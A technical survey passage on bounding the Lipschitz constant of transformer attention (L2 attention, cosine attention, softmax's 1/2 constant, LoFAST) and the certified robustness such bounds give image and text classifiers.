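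Here Varᵢ is the attention-weighted variance of the tokens. When xᵢ is zero, every score of token i is zero, so all N weights equal 1/N and the last term vanishes. The derivative is then 1/N plus the ordinary variance of the tokens. Because the other tokens can be arbitrarily far apart, this variance has no upper limit. The derivative is therefore unbounded, and no constant L can hold for all inputs.

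For the three tokens 0, t and −t, the variance is 2t²/3 and the derivative at the first token is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 1 at t = 1 and 67 at t = 10. With t = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to about 5.8, because the weights on 10 and −10 change from a third each to 66% and 9%. The further apart the other tokens are, the faster softmax shifts weight from one to another.

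The same argument works for longer vectors, with a covariance matrix in place of the variance, and it holds for every p-norm and any number of heads. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys generally doesn't make the layer Lipschitz, because some other token then has a query of zero. When Kim and colleagues searched for inputs that maximize the norm of a trained dot-product layer's Jacobian, the norm kept rising. The proof needs only three tokens, although Luo and colleagues attribute the result to unlimited sequence length.

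In a transformer, standard normalization confines the inputs of attention to a ball of some radius R. Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on this ball, but Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that, by Kim and colleagues' argument, this constant grows at least as fast as R². For vectors of 512 numbers and gains of 1, R² is 512. Centring-only normalization does not bound the inputs, so a Lipschitz certificate over all inputs then needs a different kind of attention.

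### Scoring tokens by distance

L2 attention keeps softmax and replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance:

sᵢⱼ = −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / √dₖ

In distance-based attention, two tokens attend strongly to each other if the query of one is close to the key of the other. For the tokens 0, t and −t, again with weights of 1, the derivative at the first token behaves quite differently than it does in dot-product attention.

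| t | Dot-product attention | L2 attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.00 |

Under L2 attention, the derivative peaks at about 1.65, near t = 1.35, and then falls back to 1. A distant token adds its squared distance to the variance, but its weight shrinks like exp(−distance²), much faster than the square grows. At t = 10, the first token attends almost entirely to itself.

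Kim and colleagues turn this into a general limit. Take the average squared distance from a token to all N tokens, weighted by that token's attention and measured after the same scaling as in the scores. It can't exceed the number c that solves

c · exp(c + 1) = N − 1

For three tokens, c is 0.46, and for 197 tokens it is 3.14. The variance can't exceed c either, because the mean squared distance to a point is smallest when that point is the mean.

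L2 attention is dot-product attention with the dot product doubled and a penalty on long keys. Expanding the squared distance ‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² gives ‖qᵢ‖² − 2qᵢ · kⱼ + ‖kⱼ‖², and softmax cancels ‖qᵢ‖² because it is the same for every j. *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (2025) uses a simplified form of L2 attention, which standard software libraries can run as ordinary attention with an added bias term.

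### Shared weights and the extra matrix

Besides changing the score, Kim and colleagues have to use the same matrix for queries and keys, because the limit c depends on each token having a distance of zero to itself. Each token then always keeps a substantial weight on itself, so distant tokens can't dominate.

Suppose the query and key matrices are separate, with query 2x and key x, and there are two tokens, t and 3t. The first token's query is 2t, which is halfway between the keys t and 3t, so both tokens get a weight of 1/2 even though they are 2t apart. This causes the same problem as before. The derivative of the first output with respect to the second token is 1/2 − t², or −99.5 at t = 10. With a shared matrix, the first token's query would equal its own key, and the second token would have almost no influence at t = 10.

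The other addition is a matrix that multiplies each head's output:

A = W_Q W_Qᵀ / √dₖ

Multiplying by A is necessary because a head compares tokens only through their queries, which have fewer dimensions than the tokens. Two tokens that differ only in a direction W_Q ignores have the same query, however far apart they are. Each then gives the other as much weight as itself, so the head averages two vectors that may be arbitrarily far apart. Multiplying by A removes the ignored directions from the output. Kim and colleagues expect this to do little harm because a freely trained value matrix follows, but it does mean that a head can pass on only information that it also uses to compare tokens.

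The proof also covers masked attention, which language models use to stop a token from attending to later ones, as long as each token can still attend to itself.

### How large the bounds are

The resulting theorem bounds the Lipschitz constant of a whole multi-head attention layer. In the Euclidean norm, the bound is

L₂ ≤ √(N/dₖ) · (4c + 1) · √(Σ ‖W_Q‖⁴ ‖W_V‖²) · ‖W_O‖

The sum runs over the heads, W_V is a head's value matrix, W_O is the matrix applied after joining the heads, and the norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. The theorem as printed has ‖W_Q‖² inside the root, but the last steps of the proof give the fourth power. The fourth power must be right, because A contains W_Q twice, so doubling W_Q quadruples the output for identical tokens. In the maximum norm, the bound is

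L∞ ≤ (4c + 1/√dₖ) · max(‖W_Q‖ ‖W_Qᵀ‖) · max ‖W_Vᵀ‖ · ‖W_Oᵀ‖

The maxima are over the heads, and the norm of a matrix is now its largest row sum of absolute values. Since c grows slightly more slowly than log N, the maximum-norm bound grows at most like log N and the Euclidean bound at most like √N · log N. Neither bound depends on the magnitude of the input.

A common vision transformer cuts an image into 196 patches and adds one token for the classification, which makes N = 197. With one head of dimension 64 and weight norms of 1, the Euclidean bound is

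√(197/64) · (4 · 3.14 + 1) = 1.75 · 13.5 ≈ 24

The table repeats the calculation for other sequence lengths.

| Tokens | c | Maximum-norm bound | Euclidean bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 197 | 3.14 | 12.7 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 4.42 | 17.8 | 74 |
| 10,000 | 6.36 | 25.6 | 331 |

Brau and colleagues say the weakness of L2 attention is this growth with sequence length. Using twelve heads instead of one would multiply the Euclidean bound by √12, from 24 to about 82. The figures for the maximum norm look better, but they assume row sums of 1, which is much stricter than requiring singular values of at most 1. A matrix with 64 columns can have a largest singular value of 1 and a row sum of 8.

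### A finite constant and a small one

Lipschitz bounds add across a residual sum and multiply across successive layers, so twelve attention layers, each with bound L, have a joint bound of (1 + L)¹². *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) applies the same rules. The table uses this bound to calculate radii for a margin of 3. It leaves out normalization and the feed-forward parts, and including them would make the radii even smaller.

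| Bound on each attention part | Bound on twelve layers | Certified Euclidean radius |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1 | 4,096 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.68 |

The radius in the first row is too small to be useful. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record is 1/255, or about 0.004, which is a hundred trillion times larger than that radius. Certifying a change large enough to matter would require each attention part to have a constant of around 0.1 instead of 24.

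Kim and colleagues wanted invertible networks, in which the input can be recovered from the output. A residual layer x + f(x) is invertible whenever f has a Lipschitz constant below 1. Any finite bound on the constant is enough, even a large one, because one can divide f by slightly more than the bound. They tested this with random weights and 64 tokens, one of them zero. Repeated substitution recovered the input of the L2 layer once f was scaled down far enough, but it failed for the dot-product layer.

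The same division helps a certificate less, because it only moves a network from the first row of the table to the second, where the residual connections alone still double the bound at every layer. Moving further down the table requires scaling attention down by another factor of ten, so that each layer changes its input very little.

The bounds are also only upper limits, and the true constants may be much lower. The bounds therefore can't establish that transformers have an intrinsically high Lipschitz constant, although Gupta and Verma (2023) read Kim and colleagues' estimates as a sign of this in *CertViT*, a method for certifying image models with L2 attention. The bounds still limit what a certificate can guarantee, because a certificate can use only a proven constant.

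L2 attention helps little with the other methods of proof, because its scores still contain squares of uncertain quantities and it keeps both the softmax and the product of attention weights and values.

### How much of the bound is slack

Kim and colleagues tested the maximum-norm bound on the simplest case, with one-dimensional tokens, one head and weights of 1. For sequences of N = 100 to 1,000 tokens, they searched for the input at which the layer's output changes fastest, starting from 50 random points for each length. The fastest rate of change they found is a lower limit on the true Lipschitz constant. This lower limit rose with log N at almost the same rate as the proved upper bound but stayed below it. The true constant therefore probably grows with log N in this norm, but its distance from the upper bound is uncertain because the search may have missed the worst input.

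In the Euclidean norm, the search gave erratic results, but the steepest response seemed to grow like log N, without the factor √N. That factor comes from a cautious step in the proof, where Kim and colleagues bound each token's output response separately and then combine the N bounds as if one input change could be the worst case for all of them. They leave open whether this step can be improved.

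Even removing the √N factor entirely would leave the certified radius too small to be useful. The bound for 197 tokens would fall from 24 to 1.7, but twelve layers would still have a bound of about 145,000, so a margin of 3 would certify a radius of 0.000015.

Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *A Mathematical Theory of Attention*, derive another bound for the same kind of attention, without trained query and key matrices, that grows only like √(log N). They treat a sequence as a cloud of points and measure the distance between two sequences by how far the points must move, on average, to turn one cloud into the other. This also allows comparisons between sentences of different lengths, such as a sentence with and without the word "not". However, the bound depends more strongly on the length of the vectors. For 197 tokens and 64 coordinates, the main part of the formula comes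 to about 54, and multiplying by the number of coordinates gives about 3,500. This cannot be compared directly with 24 because the metric differs, but at this size the formula offers no obvious way to get a better certificate.

### What the change costs a language model

Kim and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by training transformers to predict the next character in Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The transformers had eight heads and vectors of 512 numbers. The researchers changed dot-product attention into a fully constrained version one step at a time and tuned the training settings at each step.

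Replacing the dot product with the distance, while keeping separate query and key matrices, left the test loss almost unchanged but did not make attention Lipschitz. Sharing the matrices makes it Lipschitz, and raised the loss slightly. A wider shared matrix that restored the original parameter count did no better, so the increase didn't come from having fewer parameters. It more likely came from a restriction on what attention can express. With shared matrices, each token is at distance zero from itself, so it can never give another token more weight than it gives itself. For example, a head can't put more than half of its weight on the previous character.

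Dividing by the maximum-norm bound, which Kim and colleagues call contractive L2 attention, had the largest effect. Models that did this performed noticeably worse with the same number of layers, but adding layers made up for most of the loss.

Another comparison used a fixed learning rate instead of the usual warmup and decay schedule. The table gives each model's lowest test loss during training.

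| Layers | Dot-product | L2, shared weights | Contractive L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 4 | 1.032 | 1.040 | 1.135 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 14 | failed | 1.018 | 1.039 |
| 16 | failed | 1.027 | 1.029 |
| 18 | failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

At two layers, the contractive model gives the correct character a probability about 17% lower, on geometric average, than the dot-product model does. Its best result, with 16 layers, is within about 1% of the best dot-product result, with eight layers. L2 attention leads by only 0.009 at 12 layers, and the figures are the best test scores seen during training, so this lead is weak evidence that L2 attention performs better.

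The difference in training stability is much clearer. Dot-product models failed to train beyond ten layers, while both L2 versions trained steadily up to 18, the most that fit on one GPU. Kim and colleagues attribute the failures to the kind of input used in the proof, where one token is at zero and the rest are spread out. When they fed such sequences to trained layers, L2 attention's outputs stayed in roughly the same range as the inputs, while dot-product attention's spread much more widely.

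*A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (Castin, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) adds theoretical support. It treats depth as continuous time and follows a Gaussian cloud of tokens through attention layers with residual connections. Under softmax dot-product attention, the cloud's variance v can follow an equation such as dv/dt = 0.2v², so a variance that starts at 1 becomes infinite at t = 5. Under L2 attention, the cloud can still grow without limit as depth increases, but its variance stays finite at any finite depth. The model leaves out feed-forward layers and normalization, so it explains a tendency of attention but doesn't predict when a real network will fail.

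The stability result depends on the baseline too. Kim and colleagues used the original placement of layer normalization, but deep models train more easily with the later Pre-LN placement. With a tuned learning-rate schedule, their dot-product models could also be trained at greater depth than with a fixed rate, with some loss in performance.

L2 attention adds almost nothing to the running time, since computing the distances takes only the usual matrix products and the lengths of the queries and keys. For a five-layer model, one pass through the training data took 110 seconds with dot-product attention, 108 with L2 attention and shared weights, and 127 with the contractive version.

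None of these models came with a robustness certificate. They still used standard layer normalization outside the attention branch, where it doesn't interfere with inverting that branch but does count towards the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Kim and colleagues prove a deliberately loose bound for layer normalization in the maximum norm, which is about 512,000 per normalization step for 512 coordinates, gains of 1 and κ = 10⁻⁶. Adding layers, their remedy for the lost accuracy, also makes certification harder. Going from 8 to 16 contractive layers raises the bound from the attention residuals alone from 2⁸ = 256 to 2¹⁶ = 65,536, so the margin would have to grow 256-fold to certify the same radius.

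## What other designs bound the sensitivity of attention?

Attention is sensitive when moving one token slightly shifts weight between values that are far apart. L2 attention avoids this by giving distant tokens almost no weight. Other designs limit the scores, the values or both, and some keep the ordinary dot product but restrict its input vectors. All of these can give a finite Lipschitz constant, but making that constant small usually leaves attention barely able to distinguish tokens.

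### Cosine scores

LipsFormer, the redesigned vision transformer that introduced CenterNorm, scores two tokens by the angle between query and key. It divides each query, key and value by its length:

x̂ = x / √(‖x‖² + κ)

Here κ has the same role as in layer normalization. The attention is then

SCSA = ν · softmax(τ Q̂K̂ᵀ) V̂

The name stands for scaled cosine similarity attention. τ controls how sharply the weights can differ, and ν scales the output. The layer is Lipschitz because every score lies between −τ and τ, every value has a length of at most 1, and the division by length magnifies a change by at most 1/√κ. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, writes the formula with only the queries and keys normalized, but the layer is guaranteed to be Lipschitz only if the values are normalized too, because the weights could otherwise shift between values arbitrarily far apart.

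For N tokens, Nair tightens the bound of Qi and colleagues to

L ≤ (ν/√κ) · (N²τ‖W_K‖ + Nτ‖W_Q‖ + 2N‖W_V‖)

With 197 tokens and every other quantity set to 1, this is about 39,400, compared with 24 for L2 attention. With κ = 10⁻⁶, it is 39 million.

Most of the dependence on N is slack. A change in one query affects only that token's output, at a rate of at most τ, since keys and values have lengths of at most 1. A change in a key or a value can affect all N outputs, which contributes a factor of √N in the Euclidean norm. Adding these effects gives

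L ≤ (ν/√κ) · (√N‖W_V‖ + τ‖W_Q‖ + τ√N‖W_K‖)

which is 29/√κ in the same example. The factor 1/√κ remains, because a query of almost no length can reverse its direction after a tiny movement. Cosine attention thus brings back the weakness of layer normalization that CenterNorm removes.

Bounded scores also limit how much weight a head can put on one token. With τ = 1 and 197 tokens, no token can receive more than 3.6% of the weight. A head can put half of its weight on one token only if τ is at least 2.6, and raising τ raises the constant.

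LipsFormer reaches 81.6% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, so a network with these restrictions can still classify well. Qi and colleagues derived a Lipschitz bound for the whole network but did not use it to certify any predictions. Their spectral initialization controls the weight matrices only at the start of training, so the trained network's Lipschitz constant depends on how training changes them.

### How much softmax contributes

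Softmax appears as a factor in all of these bounds. Nair proves that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2 in every p-norm. If aᵢ is the weight on token i, its derivative is aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) with respect to token i's own score and −aᵢaⱼ with respect to the score of another token j. The absolute values in row i of the Jacobian therefore add up to 2aᵢ(1 − aᵢ), which is at most 1/2. The Jacobian is symmetric, so the same bound holds for its columns, and a standard inequality extends it to every p-norm.

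No smaller constant is possible, because the rate of change approaches 1/2 when two tokens share nearly all the weight equally. Trained models come close to this limit. When Nair perturbed their attention scores, the measured rate reached 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B.

For cosine attention, the correction nearly halves the query and key terms, since Qi and colleagues had used (N − 1)/N as softmax's constant, but it doesn't change the value term. A factor of two is too small to make a bound in the thousands useful. The result also rules out the explanation in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), which attributes attention's lack of a Lipschitz constant to the softmax calculation.

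### Orthogonal matrices and rescaled scores

*Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) aims for a Lipschitz constant of 1 and uses it for certification. The design makes every linear map in attention orthogonal, so that ‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖ and no matrix can magnify a change in its input. It then bounds the sensitivity of each softmax element and combines these bounds in a weighted sum.

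Orthogonal weight matrices alone can't bound the sensitivity of attention. In the one-dimensional counterexample of Kim and colleagues, all weights equal 1 and are therefore orthogonal, yet dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. The attention score has to change as well, and *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) does describe the design as one without dot-product attention.

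The table compares the certified Euclidean radii for this design with those of the best earlier certification method on the same embeddings.

| Task | Model | Earlier radius | New radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 3 layers | 0.061 | 1.733 |
| SST film reviews | 3 layers | 0.110 | 0.979 |
| QQP question pairs | classifier on top of BERT | 0.071 | 0.368 |

These certificates are for text classifiers, but Nair attributes a softmax constant of 1/4 to this work and proves that it is too small. A single attention weight changes at most 1/4 as fast as its own score, but the whole vector of weights can change 1/2 as fast as the vector of scores. If the certificates use 1/4 for the whole vector, the bound for each attention layer could be too low by a factor of up to two, and the bound for three layers by a factor of up to eight. Dividing the certified radii by eight would leave 0.217 on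 Yelp and 0.122 on SST, which are still larger than the earlier results, though only slightly on SST.

Rescaling the scores is a lighter change, which Brau and colleagues list as an alternative to replacing them. Castin and colleagues credit the idea to Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux, who divided the scores by a well-chosen normalization function in 2021:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / c(X)

The divisor c(X) has to grow with the input. A simple choice for one-dimensional tokens with weights of 1 is the square of the largest token, R². For the tokens 0, t and −t, the derivative at the first token is (1 + 2t²)/3 under ordinary attention. With this divisor, it is 1/3 + (2t²/3)/t², which equals 1 for every nonzero t. Doubling all tokens leaves the attention weights unchanged and doubles the output, so the layer's sensitivity doesn't depend on the size of the input.

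Like cosine attention with τ = 1, this version limits all scores to between −1 and 1, so no token among 197 can get more than 3.6% of the weight. The divisor also makes every weight depend on the largest token, so one outlier flattens attention across the whole sequence. Rescaling adds another division by an uncertain quantity for bound propagation and exact encoding to handle.

### Keeping the dot product on a ball

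Standard attention needs no new score if its inputs have limited length. Castin and colleagues prove that when every token lies within a distance R of the origin, a single head satisfies

L ≤ √3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4N + 1) + N), where A = W_Q W_Kᵀ / √dₖ

The bound grows like R² and √N. One factor of R arises because longer tokens make the scores change faster, and the other because longer tokens can lie further apart. The factor √N comes from the case where all tokens attend to the same one. Moving that token by 1 then moves all N outputs by 1, so the combined change has Euclidean length √N. For masked attention, the term 4N + 1 becomes N + 1.

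Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, improve the constant factor:

L ≤ ‖W_V‖ · √N · (1 + 2R²‖A‖)

Castin and colleagues also state a bound that doesn't depend on sequence length at all:

L ≤ ‖W_V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · exp(2‖A‖R²)

The exponential makes this bound useless for long vectors but very good for short ones. The table evaluates all three formulas for 197 tokens and one head of dimension 64, with weight matrices of norm 1, so ‖A‖ is at most 1/8. The last radius is √768, the length of a layer-normalized vector of 768 numbers with gains of 1.

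| R | Castin and colleagues | Yudin and colleagues | Length-free bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 390 | 239 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 27.7 | 4,670 | 2,710 | 7 × 10⁸⁵ |

On the unit ball, dot-product attention has a sensitivity bound of 1.8, far below L2 attention's 24 for the same number of tokens. But its scores there lie between −1/8 and 1/8, so the largest attention weight exceeds the smallest by at most 28%, and the head does little more than average its values.

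Castin and colleagues show that some inputs do produce √N growth. The local Lipschitz constant at these inputs is at least √(N − 1)/2 when W_V is the identity and N is not astronomically large, and they check that the condition on N holds for trained BERT and GPT-2 models. They also measured the local Lipschitz constant of attention layers on sequences of up to 100 tokens. In BERT, it grew roughly like N^(1/4) on ordinary text and like √N on inputs built to be difficult. In trained GPT-2, it could grow faster than √N on real text, apparently because the length of the normalized tokens varied with sequence length.

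A guarantee also has to account for the operation that keeps the tokens inside the ball. Layer normalization keeps them there, but its Lipschitz constant can be as large as 1/√κ. Projection onto the ball is safer because its constant is 1. It shortens any vector longer than R to length R and leaves the others unchanged, so it never moves two vectors further apart.

### Bounds that use the attention weights

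The formulas for a ball assume the worst possible attention pattern. Yudin and colleagues instead use the pattern that a particular input produces. Let P be the matrix of attention weights and X the matrix of tokens. The rate of change at X is at most

‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · g)

where g is a bound on the softmax Jacobian, taken over all tokens. If a token's two largest weights are a₁ and a₂, its contribution to g is a₁(1 − a₁ + a₂). This is 1/2 when two tokens share the weight equally, but close to zero when one token takes everything or when many tokens share equally.

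For 197 tokens on the unit ball, again with ‖A‖ = 1/8, the attention pattern makes a large difference. The table gives ranges because ‖P‖ lies between 1 and √197, depending on whether different tokens attend to the same places.

| Weights of each token | g | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| equal weights on all 197 tokens | 0.005 | 1.25 |
| 0.99 on one token, 0.01 on another | 0.02 | 2 to 15 |
| 0.5 on each of two tokens | 0.5 | 26 to 39 |

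In the last case, the new bound is worse than the simple bound of 18. But when Yudin and colleagues evaluated it on ViT-L, a large vision transformer, with 5,000 ImageNet images, it was considerably tighter than all earlier bounds. Their estimate of the softmax term was off by 3.5% on average.

The formula describes the rate of change at one input, but a perturbation can alter the attention pattern. To certify a model, a verifier would therefore have to bound g over the whole perturbation set. Yudin and colleagues didn't attempt this, but turned the formula into a training penalty called JaSMin, which pushes attention towards either a single token or an even spread, and tested the resulting models with attacks.

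On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the mild form of the penalty left clean accuracy at 91.1%. It raised accuracy from 27.5% to 30.3% under a standard gradient attack that could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. A stronger form raised accuracy under this attack to 32.6% but lowered clean accuracy to 88.8%. Under AutoAttack, a tougher combination of attacks, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on certified accuracy, so no verifier could certify more than 3.6% of the images at this radius. The penalty lowered the network's measured Lipschitz constant considerably, but not nearly enough for certification.

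Two related methods also constrain attention during training. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues) does this to make predictions less overconfident, and *ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) does it to protect models against synonym swaps in text and small pixel changes in images.

### Controlling the residual sum

A small constant for attention is still not enough, because adding the input to a branch with constant L gives a bound of 1 + L. LipsFormer multiplies the branch by a weight α:

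y = x + α f(x), with a bound of 1 + αL

If a network has M such sums and α = 1/M, the total bound is (1 + L/M)ᴹ, which never exceeds e^L. For L = 1, this is less than 2.72 at any depth, whereas twelve unweighted sums give 4,096. But for L = 24 and twelve sums, it is 3¹², or about 530,000. Keeping it below 2.72 would require α = 1/288, so attention would contribute very little to each block. Qi and colleagues also count DropPath, which randomly skips branches during training, as a way to lower the bound, but it can't lower the bound of the trained network, where every branch runs.

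Averaging is another option:

y = (1 − α)x + α f(x), with a bound of 1 − α + αL

If L is at most 1, the bound is at most 1 for any number of layers. Part of the apparent improvement over weighting is only a change of scale. With α = 1/2, the average is the ordinary sum divided by two, and if a linear classifier follows, this rescaling leaves the certified radius unchanged. A small α helps because it gives the branch less influence relative to the direct path.

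Some residual branches have a large Lipschitz constant, but their sum with the input has a smaller one. For example, the branch −2 max(0, x) has a constant of 2, so the general rule gives a bound of 3 for the residual sum x − 2 max(0, x). That sum equals −|x|, which has a constant of 1. Havens and colleagues constrain their weights with SDP-based Lipschitz layers, which use this kind of cancellation to keep a whole residual layer at a constant of 1.

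Attention has no such simple formula, but the sensitivity of its residual sum can still be bounded more tightly than by adding the constants of its parts. Suppose that one head changes only the first coordinate of each token and another changes only the second, each at a rate of 1. Adding the constants of the two heads and the direct path gives 3, but the true figure is 2 because no direction uses both heads. Havens and colleagues do this tighter calculation exactly for each input, which is the main reason their certificates work.

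### Certificates for standard attention

The LoFAST method bounds how far the output can move from its value at one fixed input X. This is easier than bounding how far apart the outputs of any two nearby inputs can be, and it is enough for a certificate.

LoFAST splits the change in attention's output into two parts. In one part, the attention weights stay at their values for X and only the token vectors move. The output then changes linearly, so the largest possible change for a perturbation of length ε is exactly ζε, where ζ is the largest singular value of the map

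D ↦ D + Σ Pₕ D W_V W_O

D is the perturbation, Pₕ is the weight matrix of head h, and the sum runs over the heads. A single map includes the direct path and all heads, so the calculation accounts for cancellation between them.

The other part comes from the change in the attention weights. For each head, LoFAST multiplies a bound on that change by a bound on the size of the values:

(ε/√dₖ) · (ξ + ε‖W_Q W_Kᵀ‖) · (‖X W_V W_O‖ + ε‖W_V W_O‖)

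with ξ = ‖W_Q W_KᵀXᵀ‖ + ‖X W_Q W_Kᵀ‖. The sum of both parts, δ, becomes the perturbation size for the next layer. If the margin at the end exceeds √2 · δ, the prediction is safe.

For a single attention layer and ε = 0.1, LoFAST proves that the output moves by at most 0.294, while an earlier local Lipschitz bound gives 197. An attack finds a perturbation that moves the output by 0.286, which is 97% of LoFAST's bound. Havens and colleagues assumed a softmax constant of 1, and using the correct value of 1/2 would halve the second part of the bound. This could lower the total by at most 3%, because a valid bound can't be smaller than the movement the attack found.

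The attention formula stays the same, but the bound is this tight only when the input vectors have small norms, so the rest of the network has to change. Havens and colleagues replaced layer normalization with projection onto a ball of radius √d, where d is the dimension of a token vector, and added a projection to radius 1 before each attention head. They also made the feed-forward parts and the patch embedding 1-Lipschitz, and capped the norms of each head's value and output matrices at 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

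The caps matter because errors compound. With four heads and ‖Pₕ‖ = 1, adding the constants gives the following bounds for the attention layers alone.

| Cap on W_V and W_O | One layer | Six layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.25 | 1,180 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 64 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 3.8 |

The exact value ζ can be smaller. The strictest cap still reduced clean accuracy on images, because the networks lost too much expressive power. On SST, an easier task, tighter caps didn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

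The projection also limits how selective attention can be. With tokens of length 1, query and key matrices of norm at most 1 and heads of 96 coordinates, the scores stay within ±0.10, so a token's largest attention weight is at most 1.23 times its smallest. LoFAST certifies standard dot-product attention, but in a range where attention is close to plain averaging.

The main experiments used networks with three or six layers and vectors of 384 numbers. The datasets were CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and SVHN, which has digits from house numbers. Each image was divided into only four patches of 16 by 16 pixels. To compare LoFAST with α,β-CROWN, a stronger successor to the verifier CROWN, Havens and colleagues trained smaller models with vectors of 128 numbers and checked 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy at three Euclidean radii.

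| Layers | Verifier | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | α,β-CROWN | 41.2% | 14.1% | failed | 6.7 |
| | LoFAST | 29.1% | 16.0% | 3.0% | 0.055 |
| 4 | α,β-CROWN | 42.9% | failed | failed | 13.3 |
| | LoFAST | 28.9% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 0.077 |
| 5 | α,β-CROWN | 44.7% | failed | failed | 20.4 |
| | LoFAST | 27.6% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.094 |

The radii are small. With pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.02 allows one colour value to change by 5 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values in the image to change by less than a tenth of a step each. At this radius, the general verifier certifies 12 to 17 points more than LoFAST, even on networks designed for LoFAST. The general verifier also does better on deeper networks, while LoFAST does worse because its bound grows with every layer.

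LoFAST is over 100 times faster than the general verifier, α,β-CROWN, and it returns a result at larger radii, where α,β-CROWN failed with numerical overflow. With six or more layers, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory. The two methods also certify different images, so Havens and colleagues ran LoFAST first and passed only the undecided images to α,β-CROWN. For a three-layer model at ε = 0.05, this raised certified accuracy from 14.4% to 20.0% on CIFAR-10 and cut the average time from 6.1 to 4.2 seconds. On SVHN, certified accuracy at the same radius rose from 27.5% to 29.5%. At ε = 0.02, the combination certified the same share as α,β-CROWN alone, 42.0% on CIFAR-10 and 43.7% on SVHN, in less than half the time.

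## How much certified accuracy do Lipschitz-bounded transformers reach on images?

Havens and colleagues certified standard attention at Euclidean radii of up to 0.1. Researchers who build Lipschitz-bounded image classifiers usually compare them at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. On a CIFAR-10 image, that radius allows one colour value to change by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values to change by about two-thirds of a step each. The highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this radius is 82%, from a network without attention. The highest for a network with attention is 57%, but the bound used to calculate it may be invalid.

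### Training for a wide margin

For class scores with a Lipschitz constant L, a certificate at radius 36/255 requires a margin of almost exactly 0.2 L. Ordinary training does nothing to keep L small. Gupta and Verma trained small vision transformers with L2 attention this way and calculated bounds on L ranging from 10¹³ to 10²⁸, so certification with those bounds would require margins in the trillions or higher.

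A margin loss trains the model to make predictions that can be certified. Let Kᵢ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the correct class's score and class i's score. Before computing the usual classification loss, training adds at most εKᵢ to the score of each wrong class i. If the correct class still has the highest score after the full εKᵢ is added to each wrong class, the prediction is certified at radius ε.

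An earlier method, GloRo, concentrates on the single strongest rival. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* found this inefficient when there are many classes, because the strongest rival keeps changing. During the first 100 epochs, it changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the training images in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but for only about 10% in CIFAR-10. The paper's own loss, called EMMA, raises all rivals at once, each by

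εᵢKᵢ, where εᵢ is the radius already certified against class i, limited to between 0 and ε

Suppose εKᵢ is 1.4 for every class, the correct class has a score of 5, and three rivals have scores of 6, 4.5 and 1. EMMA leaves the first rival at 6 because it is already ahead, so the network must first learn the right answer. It raises the second to 5, a tie with the correct class, and the third to 2.4. The requirement therefore becomes stricter as the network improves. EMMA raised certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 28.8% to about 30% but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

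The loss also falls when Kᵢ shrinks, so training pushes down the largest singular values of the weight matrices. Other methods control these values directly, for example by allowing only orthogonal matrices.

Both the margin loss and the limits on singular values are strong regularizers: they restrict how closely the network can fit its training data. If two images of different classes lie a distance d apart, their margins can't add up to more than √2 · L · d. The layers also share one limit on how much they can stretch distances, so if one layer doubles them, the others must together halve them. These restrictions reduce accuracy more as the task gets harder. When the number of ImageNet classes rose from 100 to 1,000, an ordinary network lost about 10% in accuracy, while the same network trained with EMMA for a radius of 1 lost about 30% in both clean and certified accuracy.

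A certificate also depends on how the program computes singular values. Many methods estimate them with power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose and measures how much the vector grows. Brau and colleagues warn that the estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. An estimate 2% too low in each of 20 layers would overstate the radius by about 50%. They also describe a formal check of a GloRo certifier that found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the certifier labeled a model robust at a radius of 1.58 on 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

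### Constraining a pre-trained transformer

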